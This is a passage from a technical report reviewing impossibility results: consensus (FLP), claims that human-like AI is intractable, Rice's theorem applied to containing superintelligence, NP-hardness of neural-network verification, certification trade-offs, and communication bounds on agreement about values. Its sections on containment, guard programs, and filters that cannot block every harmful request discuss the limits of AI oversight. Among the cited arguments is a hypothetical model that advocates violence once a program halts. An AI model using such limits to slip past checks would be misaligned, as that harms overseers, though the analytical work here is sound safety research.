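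The model's other assumptions make consensus easier. Every message arrives exactly once and uncorrupted, and machines fail only by stopping, not by sending false messages. The proof also replaces termination with the weaker requirement that at least one machine eventually decides. According to The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* (2008), the theorem settled a dispute that had lasted five to ten years. Researchers already knew how to reach consensus in synchronous networks, where delays have fixed limits.

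### How the proof works

A configuration is a snapshot of the whole network, including the internal state of every machine and all messages in transit. It is open if the machines could still decide either 0 or 1, and settled if only one of these is possible. Suppose some protocol meets all the requirements despite one possible failure.

1. At least one starting configuration is open. Take three machines that propose 000, 100, 110 or 111. Validity settles the first case on 0 and the last on 1. If all four were settled, two neighbours in this list would be settled on different values, say 100 on 0 and 110 on 1. These differ only in the second machine's proposal. If that machine stops before doing anything, the other two cannot tell the two cases apart, so they decide the same value in both, which is a contradiction.
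2. From any open configuration, the network can deliver any waiting message, possibly after some other steps, and still be open. Suppose instead that delivering a message m to machine P always settled the outcome. Then there would be two configurations, C and C′, with C′ just one step after C, such that delivering m settles the outcome on one value in C and on the other in C′.
   - If a different machine took the step from C to C′, that step and the delivery of m do not affect each other, so both orders lead to the same configuration. It would have to be settled on both values.
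   - If P took the step, let P pause at C. The other machines must decide without it, because P may be dead. But P may only be slow. When it wakes, it can receive m at once, which leads to one value, or take its other step first and then receive m, which leads to the other. The rest have already decided, so one of these outcomes breaks the agreement.
3. Start from an open configuration and give the machines turns in rotation. At each turn, deliver the oldest message waiting for that machine, using step 2 to keep the configuration open. Every message arrives, but no machine ever decides, because a decision would settle the outcome.

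No machine fails in this endless run. The possibility of a failure is enough to make such a run possible, because the other machines cannot wait indefinitely for a slow one.

### How real systems agree

Banks run databases on many machines, and the databases do agree. Fischer and colleagues wrote that their theorem does not rule out practical solutions. They saw it as a reason to study more realistic assumptions about timing and weaker requirements, such as termination with probability 1. They also gave a protocol that works if a majority of the machines are running at the start and none crashes during the run, so the difficulty comes from machines that might crash partway through.

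In 1983 Michael Ben-Or had already shown that coin flips avoid the problem. With five machines, of which at most two may stop, his method for binary values works in rounds:

1. Each machine sends its current value to all the others and waits until it has three values, counting its own. If all three are equal, it endorses that value.
2. Each machine sends its endorsement, or a blank, and again waits for three of these messages. Two endorsements never conflict, because each requires three of the five machines to hold the endorsed value.
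3. A machine that has three endorsements decides on that value. If it has one or two, it adopts the value for the next round. If it has none, it flips a coin to choose its next value.

When one machine decides, every other working machine has received at least one endorsement, because any two groups of three out of five overlap. They all adopt the same value and decide in the next round. If all five machines have to flip coins, the coins match with probability 1/16, in which case every machine decides in the next round. At that rate, the chance of still being undecided after 200 rounds is about one in 400,000. Endless runs still exist, but they have probability zero. The construction in the proof no longer works because it relies on knowing what each machine will do next, and coin flips can't be predicted.

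Clocks also help machines agree, because if every message arrives within one second, a machine that stays silent for longer must have failed. If at most one machine fails, two rounds are enough for the working machines to agree. In each round, every machine sends all the values it has received, and at the end each machine picks the smallest. At least one round has no failure, and after that round all the working machines have the same values.

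Real networks rarely guarantee a limit on message delay, though they usually behave as if they had one. Leslie Lamport's Paxos protocols take advantage of this. A leader proposes a value, and the value is final once a majority of machines accept it. If the leader sends nothing for too long, another machine takes over and first queries a majority for the values they have accepted. Any two majorities share a machine, so the new leader finds any value that might already be final. If the old leader was still running, the takeover can delay a decision but cannot cause disagreement.

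Paxos therefore does not guarantee termination, because rival leaders could in principle interrupt each other forever. In 1996 Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg showed that an unreliable failure detector is enough to prevent this if most machines keep working. The detector must eventually detect every crash and eventually stop suspecting at least one working machine, but it can keep wrongly suspecting the others.

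The 1985 theorem is unconditional and holds for small networks, so it meets the conditions on assumptions and size. It doesn't show that agreement is hard in practice, because real machines have clocks and random numbers, and users accept a tiny chance of a long delay. Engineers still rely on the theorem when they design protocols for asynchronous networks. They know from it that they have to give up one of the guarantees, so they don't look for a way to keep them all.

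### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues made a much broader claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (September 2024). They say they have proved that creating systems with human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and they conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades or so will be at best a "decoy" that only looks human-like.

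Their argument concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. She has perfect data and can use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet. The data are pairs (s, b), where s is a situation written as n bits and b is something a person might do in it. They come from a probability distribution D. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of human-like ones in situation s. The formal problem, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than a given limit K, such that

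Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n),

where s is a random situation from D. Dr. Ingenia only has to succeed with probability δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be small, as long as they shrink no faster than 1/nᵈ for some constant d.

This is a very low bar. If 4 of 16 possible behaviours are human-like in every situation, a program that picks at random succeeds 25% of the time. If n is 1,000 and ε(n) is 1/n, Dr. Ingenia's program needs to succeed only 25.1% of the time.

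The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The data are pairs (x, y), where x has n bits and y is a single bit. They are promised to fit one of two cases, and the task is to tell which. In the first case, some efficient program of size at most k always predicts y correctly from x. In the second case, no program of size at most k is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^c), for a constant c between 0 and 1. With n = 1,000 and c = 1/2, the excess over one half is about one in three billion.

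Suppose that a fast learning method M solves AI-by-Learning. Then we can solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour, set K = k, and run M on samples to get a program A.
2. Test A on fresh samples. For example, 40,000 of them are enough to distinguish a success rate of 51% from one of 50%.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the best program.
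4. If it does noticeably better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, M will probably find one that beats chance by a noticeable margin, and if not, no program short enough can do so. But in 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast algorithm unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm. The Ingenia theorem is therefore conditional on some problem in NP having no such algorithm (NP ⊄ BPP). This assumption implies P ≠ NP and is about as widely believed. The refutations of October 2026 do not affect it.

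### Guerzhoy's reply

The reduction is valid for the formal problem, but what D stands for is disputed. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning with D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof M has to learn from the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance, which can come from any distribution that a fast program can sample. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identified this as the central flaw. If a method learned human behaviour well but failed completely on these other distributions, the reduction would not work. He quotes the appendix to the original paper, which requires M to succeed "regardless of the distribution". A method that met this requirement could learn nearly anything that a short program can do, which is far more than human-like AI needs.

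Guerzhoy illustrates the flaw by replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection. The mathematics doesn't change, so the same proof would show that learning to label these photographs is intractable, yet programs learned to do it well in 2012. The proof would also apply to learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, a rule that fits in one line of code.

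The theorem sets so low a bar that, if it applied to human behaviour, no fast method could learn to predict that behaviour even slightly better than chance once situations were complex enough. But language models already predict what people write far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that existing systems fall short of even this low standard, and they cite studies in which systems that seemed human-like failed stricter tests. Those failures show that the systems differ from people, but a system can differ from people and still beat chance by a wide margin.

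Van Rooij and colleagues seem not to have published a reply as of early December 2026. The nearest thing to an answer is that D is not completely arbitrary, because a fast program must be able to sample it. Guerzhoy says that both the paper and Iris van Rooij present this restriction as significant, but argues that it excludes very little. A fast program can also sample pairs in which b is a cryptographic hash of s. The hash scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody knows how to learn the pattern, and nobody has shown that human behaviour resembles such pairs.

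A better defence starts from the generality of human thought, which the original paper stresses. A person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any algorithm, including a cipher, so some human behaviour may be unlearnable from examples. Guerzhoy doubts that this is enough. People write down intermediate steps, which make learning easier if the data include them, and most of the complicated algorithms they carry out probably already exist as computer code. Hiding a secret key from the learner does make a cipher unlearnable, but this failure is uninteresting because another person without the key couldn't predict the output either.

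The defence also conflicts with the low bar. Suppose that 1% of situations involve ciphers and the rest are ordinary yes-or-no questions on which a program matches a person's answer 60% of the time. Even if the program only guesses on the ciphers, its overall rate is 59.9%, well above chance. The defence would save the theorem only if nearly all human behaviour looked random to every fast learner.

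The theorem that Van Rooij and colleagues rely on also gives no number of steps for any particular n. Its assumption allows, for example, an algorithm that takes n^(log₂ n) steps. At a billion steps per second, that algorithm would take about five hours for n = 100, though n = 1,000 would be far beyond any computer. To support their inference that human-like AI is out of reach for decades, they would need a concrete bound at a realistic n.

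Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human-like AI is possible or that learning human behaviour is easy. His reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original paper.

### Every case and this case

The Ingenia theorem shows, under its assumption, that every fast learning method fails on some distribution for which a good program exists. The headline claim is that every fast method fails on one particular distribution, that of human behaviour. This claim does not follow from the theorem, because the distribution in the theorem can be different for each method.

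Guerzhoy compares this to calling a particular satisfiability formula hard because satisfiability is NP-complete. The formula may have only two literals per clause, so each clause is an implication: "a or b" means that if a is false, b must be true. A program can test such a formula in polynomial time by following the chains of implications and looking for a variable that must be false if it is true and true if it is false.

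The consensus theorem has the same form. For every protocol, some pattern of delays prevents a decision, but delays in ordinary networks are not tailored to the protocol, so the bad pattern rarely lasts. An attacker who controls the delays could try to produce it deliberately. The protocol can then no longer avoid the hard case, and if it relies on time-outs, it may stop making progress for as long as the attack continues.

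No one can prove that a single case of fixed size requires a long running time, because a method could have the answer stored. Here, such a method would ignore the data and print a human-like program, if a short enough one exists. Nobody knows how to write this method, but complexity theory does not count the effort of discovering it. A lower bound must therefore cover a whole family of cases or limit something other than computing time, such as the information a method receives. For example, if the data do not distinguish between two possibilities that require different answers, no amount of computing can determine which one holds.

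Evidence about a particular case can also come from outside mathematics. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, points out that physical processes on Earth have already produced creatures with human-level language. He argues that if producing them is intractable for any physical process, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks the human case itself is intractable. It is weaker evidence that machine learning will succeed, because evolution did not learn from recorded behaviours and ran for billions of years across a whole planet.

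Cryptographers also need the particular instances they use to be hard, which doesn't follow from a proof that some instances are hard. They solve this problem by choosing random instances themselves. For discrete logarithms with a fixed prime, typical instances are as hard as any, because a program can convert any instance into a random one whose solution gives the solution to the original. Nobody has found a comparable way to convert an arbitrary learning problem into a typical sample of human behaviour, and a repaired Ingenia theorem would need one.

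## Proofs that AI systems cannot be fully checked

The Ingenia theorem is about building AI systems, while other proofs are about checking whether a finished system will ever do something its developers forbid. Many rely on Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem, which follows from Turing's result about the halting problem.

### Rice's theorem

Suppose a company sells a checker that takes the text of any program and always answers correctly whether that program would ever delete a customer's files. We could use it to find out whether a program T stops on an input x. We write a new program W, which does two things:

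1. Run T on x in a sealed-off part of memory and ignore its output.
2. Delete the files.

The program W deletes the files exactly when the program T stops on input x. We give the checker W's text without running W, and the checker's answer shows whether T stops on x. This would work for every T and x, but Turing proved that no program can do this, so the checker cannot exist. Whether a program ever deletes the files is therefore undecidable, meaning that no program answers the question correctly in every case.

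For example, T might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured that no such number exists. The checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture to classify W correctly.

Rice's theorem extends this to every property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have it and some do not. Suppose a program that runs forever without output lacks the property. (If it has the property, we can use the opposite property instead.) Let G be a program that has the property, and let W be a program that runs T on x and then behaves like G. If T stops, W computes the same thing as G and has the property. If T runs forever, so does W, and W lacks the property. A checker for the property would therefore solve the halting problem. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length.

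### From checking to containment

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the same construction with "harm humans" in place of deleting files. It defines containment as a control procedure that blocks a program if running it would harm people and allows it otherwise. Such a procedure would have to decide which programs are harmful, and no procedure can do this for all programs.

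To apply this to a superintelligence, they assume that it can simulate any program on any input and that its language includes an operation that harms people. In their view, a system that could help with epidemics or climate change would have to be this general, so engineers could not restrict it to the kinds of program they know how to verify. In the abstract of their 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, they claimed that containment is impossible. In the 2021 version, they claim this only for "total containment" and add that in the best case people would have to accept an arbitrarily small error rate.

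*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists more than forty impossibility results and concludes that the limits of deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security. The paper also rates, in a table, how well each result is proved. Rice's theorem and the containment result are listed as proved. The claim that AI is uncontrollable is listed as proved only "under degenerate conditions", and the claim that AI systems cannot be safely interrupted is listed as open.

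More recent versions tend to combine the same mathematics with modest advice. *The hard problem of hard alignment* (2023) describes a language model that writes a harmless sentence for each step of a program's run and advocates violence if the program stops. The post acknowledges that most alignment researchers want to reduce risk, not achieve perfection. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, repeats the argument of Alfonseca and colleagues, lists four other limits, and recommends managing risk instead of seeking complete control.

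### Developers choose what to build

Rice's theorem rules out a checker for arbitrary programs, but a developer needs to check only the program they intend to use. They can avoid the hard instances by choosing a program that is easy to check. This is the main recommendation of *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025). If developers start from components that provably have a property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, they can build infinitely many systems that have it.

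Alfonseca and colleagues have a partial answer. If a single system can run any program it is given, varying its input is enough to make the problem undecidable. But a system that can simulate a program won't necessarily harm people when the simulation ends. They quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper and pencil is in effect a universal machine. Such a person could trace T to its last step and then harm no one. The proof needs a system that would also obey the instruction to harm people once T stops. A laptop would obey an equivalent instruction to delete its files, so the theorem also applies to laptops if we ignore their limited memory, and people use laptops safely enough.

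Containment does not always require prediction either. A guard program can run W one step at a time and stop it just before it deletes anything. Melo and colleagues propose a similar method for AI systems, in which a judge program inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. This works if a program can recognise the forbidden act when it is about to happen. Deleting a file is easy to recognise, but harm to people may come weeks after the message that caused it. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that for some models no filter that runs much faster than the model can block every harmful request.

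### Systems that always stop

Melo and colleagues also argue that the problem becomes decidable if the AI system always stops. A neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input. If its inputs are L bits long, a program can decide the problem by running the network on all 2ᴸ inputs and checking every output, although this is infeasible in practice even for L = 100. An agent that calls a network repeatedly until the network produces a stop signal might run forever, so Melo and colleagues suggest a fixed limit on the number of rounds.

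Even if a program always stops, its behavior may be undecidable unless the length of its input is limited. For example, a program could take a number n, run T on x for n steps, and delete the files if T has stopped by then. This program stops on every input, but deciding whether some input makes it delete the files is the halting problem, because n can be arbitrarily large. The argument of Melo and colleagues works because they also fix L.

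Real computers have limited memory. A machine with M bits of memory has 2ᴹ possible states, so without new input it must either stop within 2ᴹ steps or repeat itself forever. Strictly speaking, undecidability therefore never applies to a single physical machine with limited input. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo et al., 2024, preprint) points out that a system may be misaligned even if its alignment is decidable, meaning that people can in principle find out whether it is aligned.

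In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that any fixed, finite system is decidable, though checking it may take too long. He objects that an AI system able to rewrite itself could become any of infinitely many finite systems, and Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can decide which logical statements hold in all finite structures. He also applies Rice's theorem to self-modification, arguing that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a safety property will survive the next change. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

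That conclusion is too strong, because developers can restrict which changes are possible. Suppose a system rewrites its planning code every night but can reach the customer's files only through a small gate that it cannot alter and that has no delete command. One proof about the gate is enough to show that the system will never delete a file, however much its plans change. Gumbau Mezquita rightly counts such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality, but his theorem doesn't measure how much is lost.

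### Checkers that may answer "unknown"

Rice's theorem rules out only checkers that give a correct yes or no for every program. The contradiction disappears if the checker may also answer "unknown". In a language with a single command for deleting files, a checker could approve every program whose text lacks that command and answer "unknown" for the rest. It would never approve a dangerous program, and it would answer "unknown" for W, whatever T is.

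A developer can then discard every design that the checker does not approve, though this means losing safe designs along with unsafe ones. Compilers that check types likewise reject some programs that would have run correctly. The approach is useful only if some approved designs are capable enough to be worth building. Alfonseca and colleagues think none would be, but this is a judgement about engineering that their theorem does not support.

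### Verifying a neural network is NP-hard

For a fixed network with bounded inputs, the remaining obstacle is computing time. The verification problem is to decide, given a network, a range for each of its inputs and a limit on its output, whether the output stays below the limit for all inputs in those ranges. The standard results concern networks of ReLU units. Each unit adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that finding a violation in such a network is NP-complete.

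A short reduction from 3-SAT shows why it is hard:

1. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. In a clause, x has the value x, and NOT x has the value 1 − x.
2. For a clause whose entries have values a, b and c, compute 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c). If every variable is 0 or 1, this equals 1 for a true clause and 0 for a false one.
3. For each variable, compute max(0, x − ½) + max(0, ½ − x), which is the distance between x and ½. It reaches its maximum of ½ only when x is exactly 0 or 1.
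4. Output the sum of all these numbers.

With m clauses and n variables, the output never exceeds m + n/2, and it reaches that value only if some assignment makes every clause true. The three-clause formula reduced to Independent Set earlier in this report gives a network of nine ReLU units whose output must stay below a limit of 4.5. Setting x to 1 and y and z to 0 produces 3 + 1.5 = 4.5, which violates the limit. Setting all three to ½ produces only 3, because the terms from step 3 are zero.

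If P ≠ NP, no fast method can verify every ReLU network. But the proof uses networks constructed to encode logical formulas, so it doesn't show whether networks produced by ordinary training are hard to verify.

### What a certificate can guarantee

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, examines three properties that people might want from a procedure for certifying AI systems:

- soundness: it certifies only aligned systems;
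- completeness: it certifies every aligned system;
- tractability: its running time is polynomial in the number of the system's parameters.

The paper, posted in March and revised in May, argues that no procedure can be sound, complete and fast, although any two are possible. Part of the argument is that a sound and complete procedure would have to solve the verification problem exactly, which the hardness result above shows cannot be done quickly if P ≠ NP. For systems that can run any program, Rice's theorem rules out such a procedure, even with unlimited time. Agarwal notes that deployed language models have limited context and precision, so the NP-hardness result applies to them rather than Rice's theorem.

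The rest of the argument is about information, because a fast procedure can test only a limited number of inputs. If an aligned system and a misaligned one behave identically on all of those inputs, the procedure must give both the same verdict. A sound procedure must reject the misaligned system, so it also rejects the aligned one and is therefore incomplete. If a system misbehaves on just one of 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, a billion random tests have less than one chance in 10²¹ of finding that input.

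This second argument applies only to procedures that test inputs, but Agarwal's definition gives the procedure the whole system, so it could also read the parameters. In the paper's example, a system outputs 1 when its input exceeds a threshold θ, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those numbers, so tests elsewhere cannot distinguish them. But a single test at 0.05 can, and a procedure that reads θ can immediately determine whether the system is aligned. Reading the parameters is less helpful in a large network, because working out what they imply is the NP-hard problem again. The NP-hardness result alone rules out having all three properties if P ≠ NP.

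A method that gives up any one of the three can still be useful. Exact solvers such as Reluplex and Marabou give up tractability. They can verify moderately sized networks, for example in embedded controllers, but may take exponential time. Statistical testing gives up soundness. If a system passes 4.6 million random tests, people can be 99% confident that it fails on fewer than one in a million inputs drawn the same way. This gives no assurance about inputs drawn differently, such as those an attacker would choose.

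Fast but incomplete methods can compute bounds on a network's output and answer "unknown" when the bounds are too loose. Suppose two units each output x for inputs x between 0 and 1, and the network outputs 1 plus the first minus the second. The output is always 1. A method that treats the two units as unrelated gives bounds of 0 and 2, so it cannot certify that the output is at least 0.5. If we split the input range in half, the bounds for each half are 0.5 and 1.5, which is enough to certify it.

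Agarwal tried this kind of method on a network with 32 ReLU units, trained to output at least 0.5 whenever both of its inputs are between 0.5 and 1. The method certified boxes covering up to 49% of that region but failed at 64% and above. For the whole region, it could guarantee only an output of at least 0.0002. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the theorem, but 32 units with two inputs divide the plane into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each, so an exact check would be quick. Either the method was too crude, or the network, which was only 95% accurate, does violate the requirement.

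### Are safe systems too rare to find?

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes a different kind of argument, that training could never produce a safe system. It states a theorem that the robustly safe ReLU networks have measure zero among all parameter settings, so a random setting is robustly safe with probability zero, just as a random point in a plane has probability zero of lying on a given line. When the paper appeared in June 2025, Yao said that a Lean verification of the core theorems was in progress.

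The published proof has an error. It rests on the claim that an arbitrarily small change to a network's parameters can always push its safety margin below ε, the minimum for the network to count as robustly safe. This is false for a network whose margin is 2ε. The margin changes continuously, as stated in the proof, so small enough changes leave it above ε. All the nearby networks are therefore safe too, and together they fill a positive volume.

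A single unit is enough for a counterexample. It outputs max(0, wx + b) for x between 0 and 1, and it counts as unsafe if the output can reach 1. If w and b are both between −0.4 and 0.4, the output never exceeds 0.8. These safe settings form a square of area 0.64.

Yao also sampled 50,000 simple policies at random and found that 0.372% of them, or about 186, had a hazard probability below 1%. The paper cites this as support for the theorem, but if such policies had measure zero, a random sample would almost surely contain none.

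Even a correct theorem of this kind would not constrain training much, because training does not pick parameters at random. Suppose training adjusts two numbers, a and b, to make a² + b² as small as possible. The only minimum is the point a = b = 0, which has measure zero. Gradient descent moves each number against its slope, here 2a and 2b. Starting from a = 3 and b = 1 with a step size of ½, it subtracts 3 from a and 1 from b, reaching the minimum exactly in one step.

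In a separate theorem about training, Yao concludes that a training path almost never meets the safe set. The theorem assumes that the safe set is very thin and that training paths avoid thin sets. The second assumption fails when training is aimed at a thin set. For example, gradient descent goes straight to the point a = b = 0, which is thin in the required sense. More seriously, developers may train on a score that only approximates safety, and training would then reach the wrong set, whatever its measure.

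Yao's hardness result for verification also has a gap. The construction turns a logical formula with m variables into a policy that is safe exactly when the formula is always true. It proves hardness only for error tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ. Yao argues that society will demand a tolerance of about 10⁻⁹, which is below 2⁻ᵐ only if m is at most 29. A program can then try every input, since there are at most about 540 million.

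### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do, has proposed an assumption that supports the opposite view. Its computational no-coincidence conjecture, published in 2025, builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics usually has a reason.

The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which turn strings of 3n bits into strings of 3n bits without giving two inputs the same output. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If their outputs looked random, about one in 1,024 of those outputs, or about a thousand in total, would also end in ten zeros. The chance that none would is roughly one in 10⁴⁴⁵.

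Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, if a circuit only flips the last bit, an input ending in 0 always gives an output ending in 1. The conjecture is that there is always some such reason, which a single polynomial-time checker can verify when given the circuit and a string of advice. For every circuit with the property, some advice of polynomial length would make this checker accept, but for 99% of random circuits no advice would.

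If something similar holds for neural networks, then whenever a network never produces a forbidden output that chance alone would often produce, there is a short explanation that a fast program can recognise. This is compatible with NP-hardness because the program is given the explanation as advice and does not have to be sound. It may accept some circuits that lack the property, as long as it accepts few random circuits. A network that behaves well on all but one input might therefore pass, so passing would not prove that a network is safe. The conjecture also does not imply that anyone can find the explanation in a reasonable time.

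## Lower bounds on learning and agreeing on human values

Verifying a single fixed network would be easy with unlimited computing power, but Rice's theorem would still hold. So would two results about human values, because they concern limits on information. The first is a lower bound on how much people and AI systems must communicate before they agree. The second is a limit on what anyone can infer from a person's behaviour.

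### Communication complexity

In 1979 Andrew Yao introduced a way to measure difficulty that ignores computing time. Two people, Alice and Bob, each hold part of the input, and the measure counts only the bits a method has them exchange.

Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a string of 100 bits and want to know whether the strings are equal. However fast their computers are, any method without randomness requires them to exchange at least 100 bits in the worst case. If they always exchanged fewer, there would be fewer possible conversations than strings, so some two different strings x and y would lead to the same conversation when both people hold x as when both hold y. If Alice holds x and Bob holds y, they would also have that conversation and wrongly conclude that the strings are equal.

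Shared random bits do help. Alice and Bob use them to pick a random set of positions, and Alice sends one bit that tells Bob whether her string has an odd number of 1s there. Bob compares it with the same bit for his own string. If the strings differ, the two bits differ half the time. After 20 such tests, the chance of missing a difference is below one in a million.

### Nayebi's model of agreement

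In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) uses this kind of counting to look for limits on alignment that hold for any method. There are N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives. Each objective has D possible states of the world and a function f that gives every state a score between 0 and 1. Each agent starts with a prior probability for each state and private evidence that rules some states out. When it receives a message, it also rules out the states in which the sender would have sent a different one.

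The agents agree if, for every objective and every two agents i and k,

Pr(|E_i[f] − E_k[f]| ≤ ε) > 1 − δ,

where E_i[f] is the score that agent i expects, given its prior and everything it has learned. The tolerance ε is how far apart two expectations may be, and δ limits how often they may be further apart.

The function f is the same for everyone, so a difference in values has to enter the model as private evidence, such as Alice's knowledge of how much she cares about privacy. The agents are honest, reason perfectly and have unlimited computing power. Nayebi chose these ideal conditions, arguing that if alignment is hard here, it can only be harder with real people and AI systems.

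The main lower bound is that for some objectives and priors, every protocol must exchange Ω(M N² log(1/ε)) bits. The proof, in an earlier preprint (Nayebi, 2025, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*), starts with two agents.

### Two agents, one objective

Alice and an AI called Rob each privately know a whole number from 1 to 1,024, with all numbers equally likely. The score f is the sum of the two numbers divided by 2,048. Before they talk, each expects the other's number to be 512.5, so their expected scores differ by the difference between the numbers divided by 2,048. With ε = 0.01, they agree only if the numbers are within 20 of each other, which happens about 4% of the time, but with δ = 0.1, they need to agree more than 90% of the time.

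For any number Alice holds and any message Rob sends, at most 41 of Rob's 1,024 possible numbers bring his expectation within 0.01 of hers. Four bits allow only 16 messages, so their expectations can be this close for at most 16 × 41 = 656 of Rob's numbers, or 64%. Rob must therefore send at least five bits, and the same argument applies to Alice. (The preprint's formula gives six, because it counts only half of the range within 0.01.) Six bits each are enough, because if each reports which of 64 blocks of 16 numbers contains their own, their expectations differ by at most 15/2,048, or about 0.007.

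In general, the number of bits needed grows like log(1/ε), so each of them needs about three more bits for a tolerance ten times as strict. If there are M objectives with separate numbers, they need M times as many bits. In Nayebi's example with five objectives (helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty, refusal and privacy), Alice and Rob would need between 50 and 60 bits.

This part of the argument is sound. It also applies to watching Alice or scanning her brain, since both transmit bits from her to Rob, as conversation does.

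### Thousands of agents

The preprint extends its result from two agents to N by multiplying the number of bits two agents must exchange by the number of pairs, N(N − 1)/2. If each pair needs ten bits per objective, three agents with five objectives would need 150 bits. A thousand agents with a thousand objectives would need about five billion bits, or roughly 600 megabytes. Computers routinely exchange that much data, so even if the bound is right, it is not prohibitive at this scale.

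Multiplying by the number of pairs is a mistake, because one message can serve many pairs. Suppose a thousand agents each have a ten-bit number, and the score depends on the sum. If 999 of them send their numbers to the last one, it can add them up and send everyone the total, which fits in 20 bits. Everyone then knows the score exactly, after about 30,000 bits of communication for one objective, whereas counting pairs gives five million. Nobody seems to have made this objection in print, but it is easy to check.

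The proof also uses scores outside the range from 0 to 1 that the model requires. With a thousand agents, the sum divided by 2,048 can reach 500. If we rescale the score to fit, a single agent's number can change it by at most 0.001, so at a tolerance of 0.01 everyone agrees before anyone sends a message.

The published version states the same bound and leaves the proof to an extended version. Some other family of objectives might require N² messages, but the preprint's proof doesn't establish this. Growth proportional to M × N is much easier to defend. If only Alice and Rob have evidence about an objective, every other agent has to be told the answer, which takes about log(1/ε) bits per agent if messages go to one agent at a time. The number of bits per agent then doesn't depend on how many agents there are.

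Time is the scarce resource for people. If Alice can answer one question with six bits of precision every ten seconds, she needs less than three hours for a thousand objectives, but almost four months for a million, working without a break.

### How structure cuts the cost

The bound grows with M because the proof gives every objective its own independent number. If Alice's answers to a thousand questions all follow from 20 underlying attitudes, and Rob knows how they follow, she only has to describe the attitudes. At six bits each, the attitudes take 120 bits, while separate answers would take 6,000. Prior knowledge also reduces communication. Alice doesn't have to send a number that Rob can already predict closely enough, and a language model trained on human writing starts with a lot of such knowledge.

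Nayebi concludes that "all human values" are intractable to encode, using the phrase to mean sets of values that are exponentially large or contain an enormous amount of independent information. One example is a separate, unrelated preference for each combination of 100 yes-or-no facts, which makes about 10³⁰ preferences. No person has values like that, because a human brain has roughly 10¹⁵ synapses and can't store 10³⁰ unrelated preferences, even if each synapse holds many bits. Learning what a person does store might still take longer than a lifetime, but the theorem gives no estimate of how much a person stores.

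### Protocols that reach agreement

Nayebi also gives protocols in which the agents repeatedly announce their expected scores. They reach agreement after at most

O(M N² D + M³ N⁷ / (ε² δ²))

messages, even if they only announce "high", "medium" or "low".

The first term arises because the agents start with different priors. Until they agree, some agent rules out a state at least once every N messages or so, and each of the N agents can do this at most D times. By then, according to the theorem, their beliefs are consistent with a single shared prior. The second term comes from a 2005 result by Aaronson. Once agents share a prior, their announced expectations move like a random walk in steps of about ε, and a walk like this cannot stay between 0 and 1 for much more than 1/ε² steps. The high powers of N and M appear because every pair must agree on every objective, which leaves each pair only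 a small share of the permitted failures, and because the agents may be connected in a ring.

Nayebi describes the upper and lower bounds as close, apart from polynomial terms. In the example with Alice and Rob, the second term alone is 128 million messages, ignoring constants, though 12 bits are enough. The protocols therefore show that agreement is possible but give little idea of how much communication it needs.

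The dependence on D matters more, because D, the number of states, is about 10³⁰ with just 100 yes-or-no facts. But if the agents' combined evidence identifies the true state, they need far fewer messages. Each agent can describe its evidence to a coordinator, who then announces the state. This takes at most 100 bits per agent in each direction, because log₂ D bits are enough to name one of D possibilities.

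If the combined evidence does not identify the state, the agents may never agree. Suppose neither Alice nor Rob has any private evidence, and the score is 1 in the first of two states and 0 in the second. Alice gives the first state probability 0.9 and Rob gives it 0.1. Each would send the same messages in both states, so the messages rule nothing out, and their expectations stay 0.8 apart forever. The theorem as stated makes no exception for this case, so it seems to need a further condition. This is also the case that looks most like a pure conflict of values, where both sides have all the facts.

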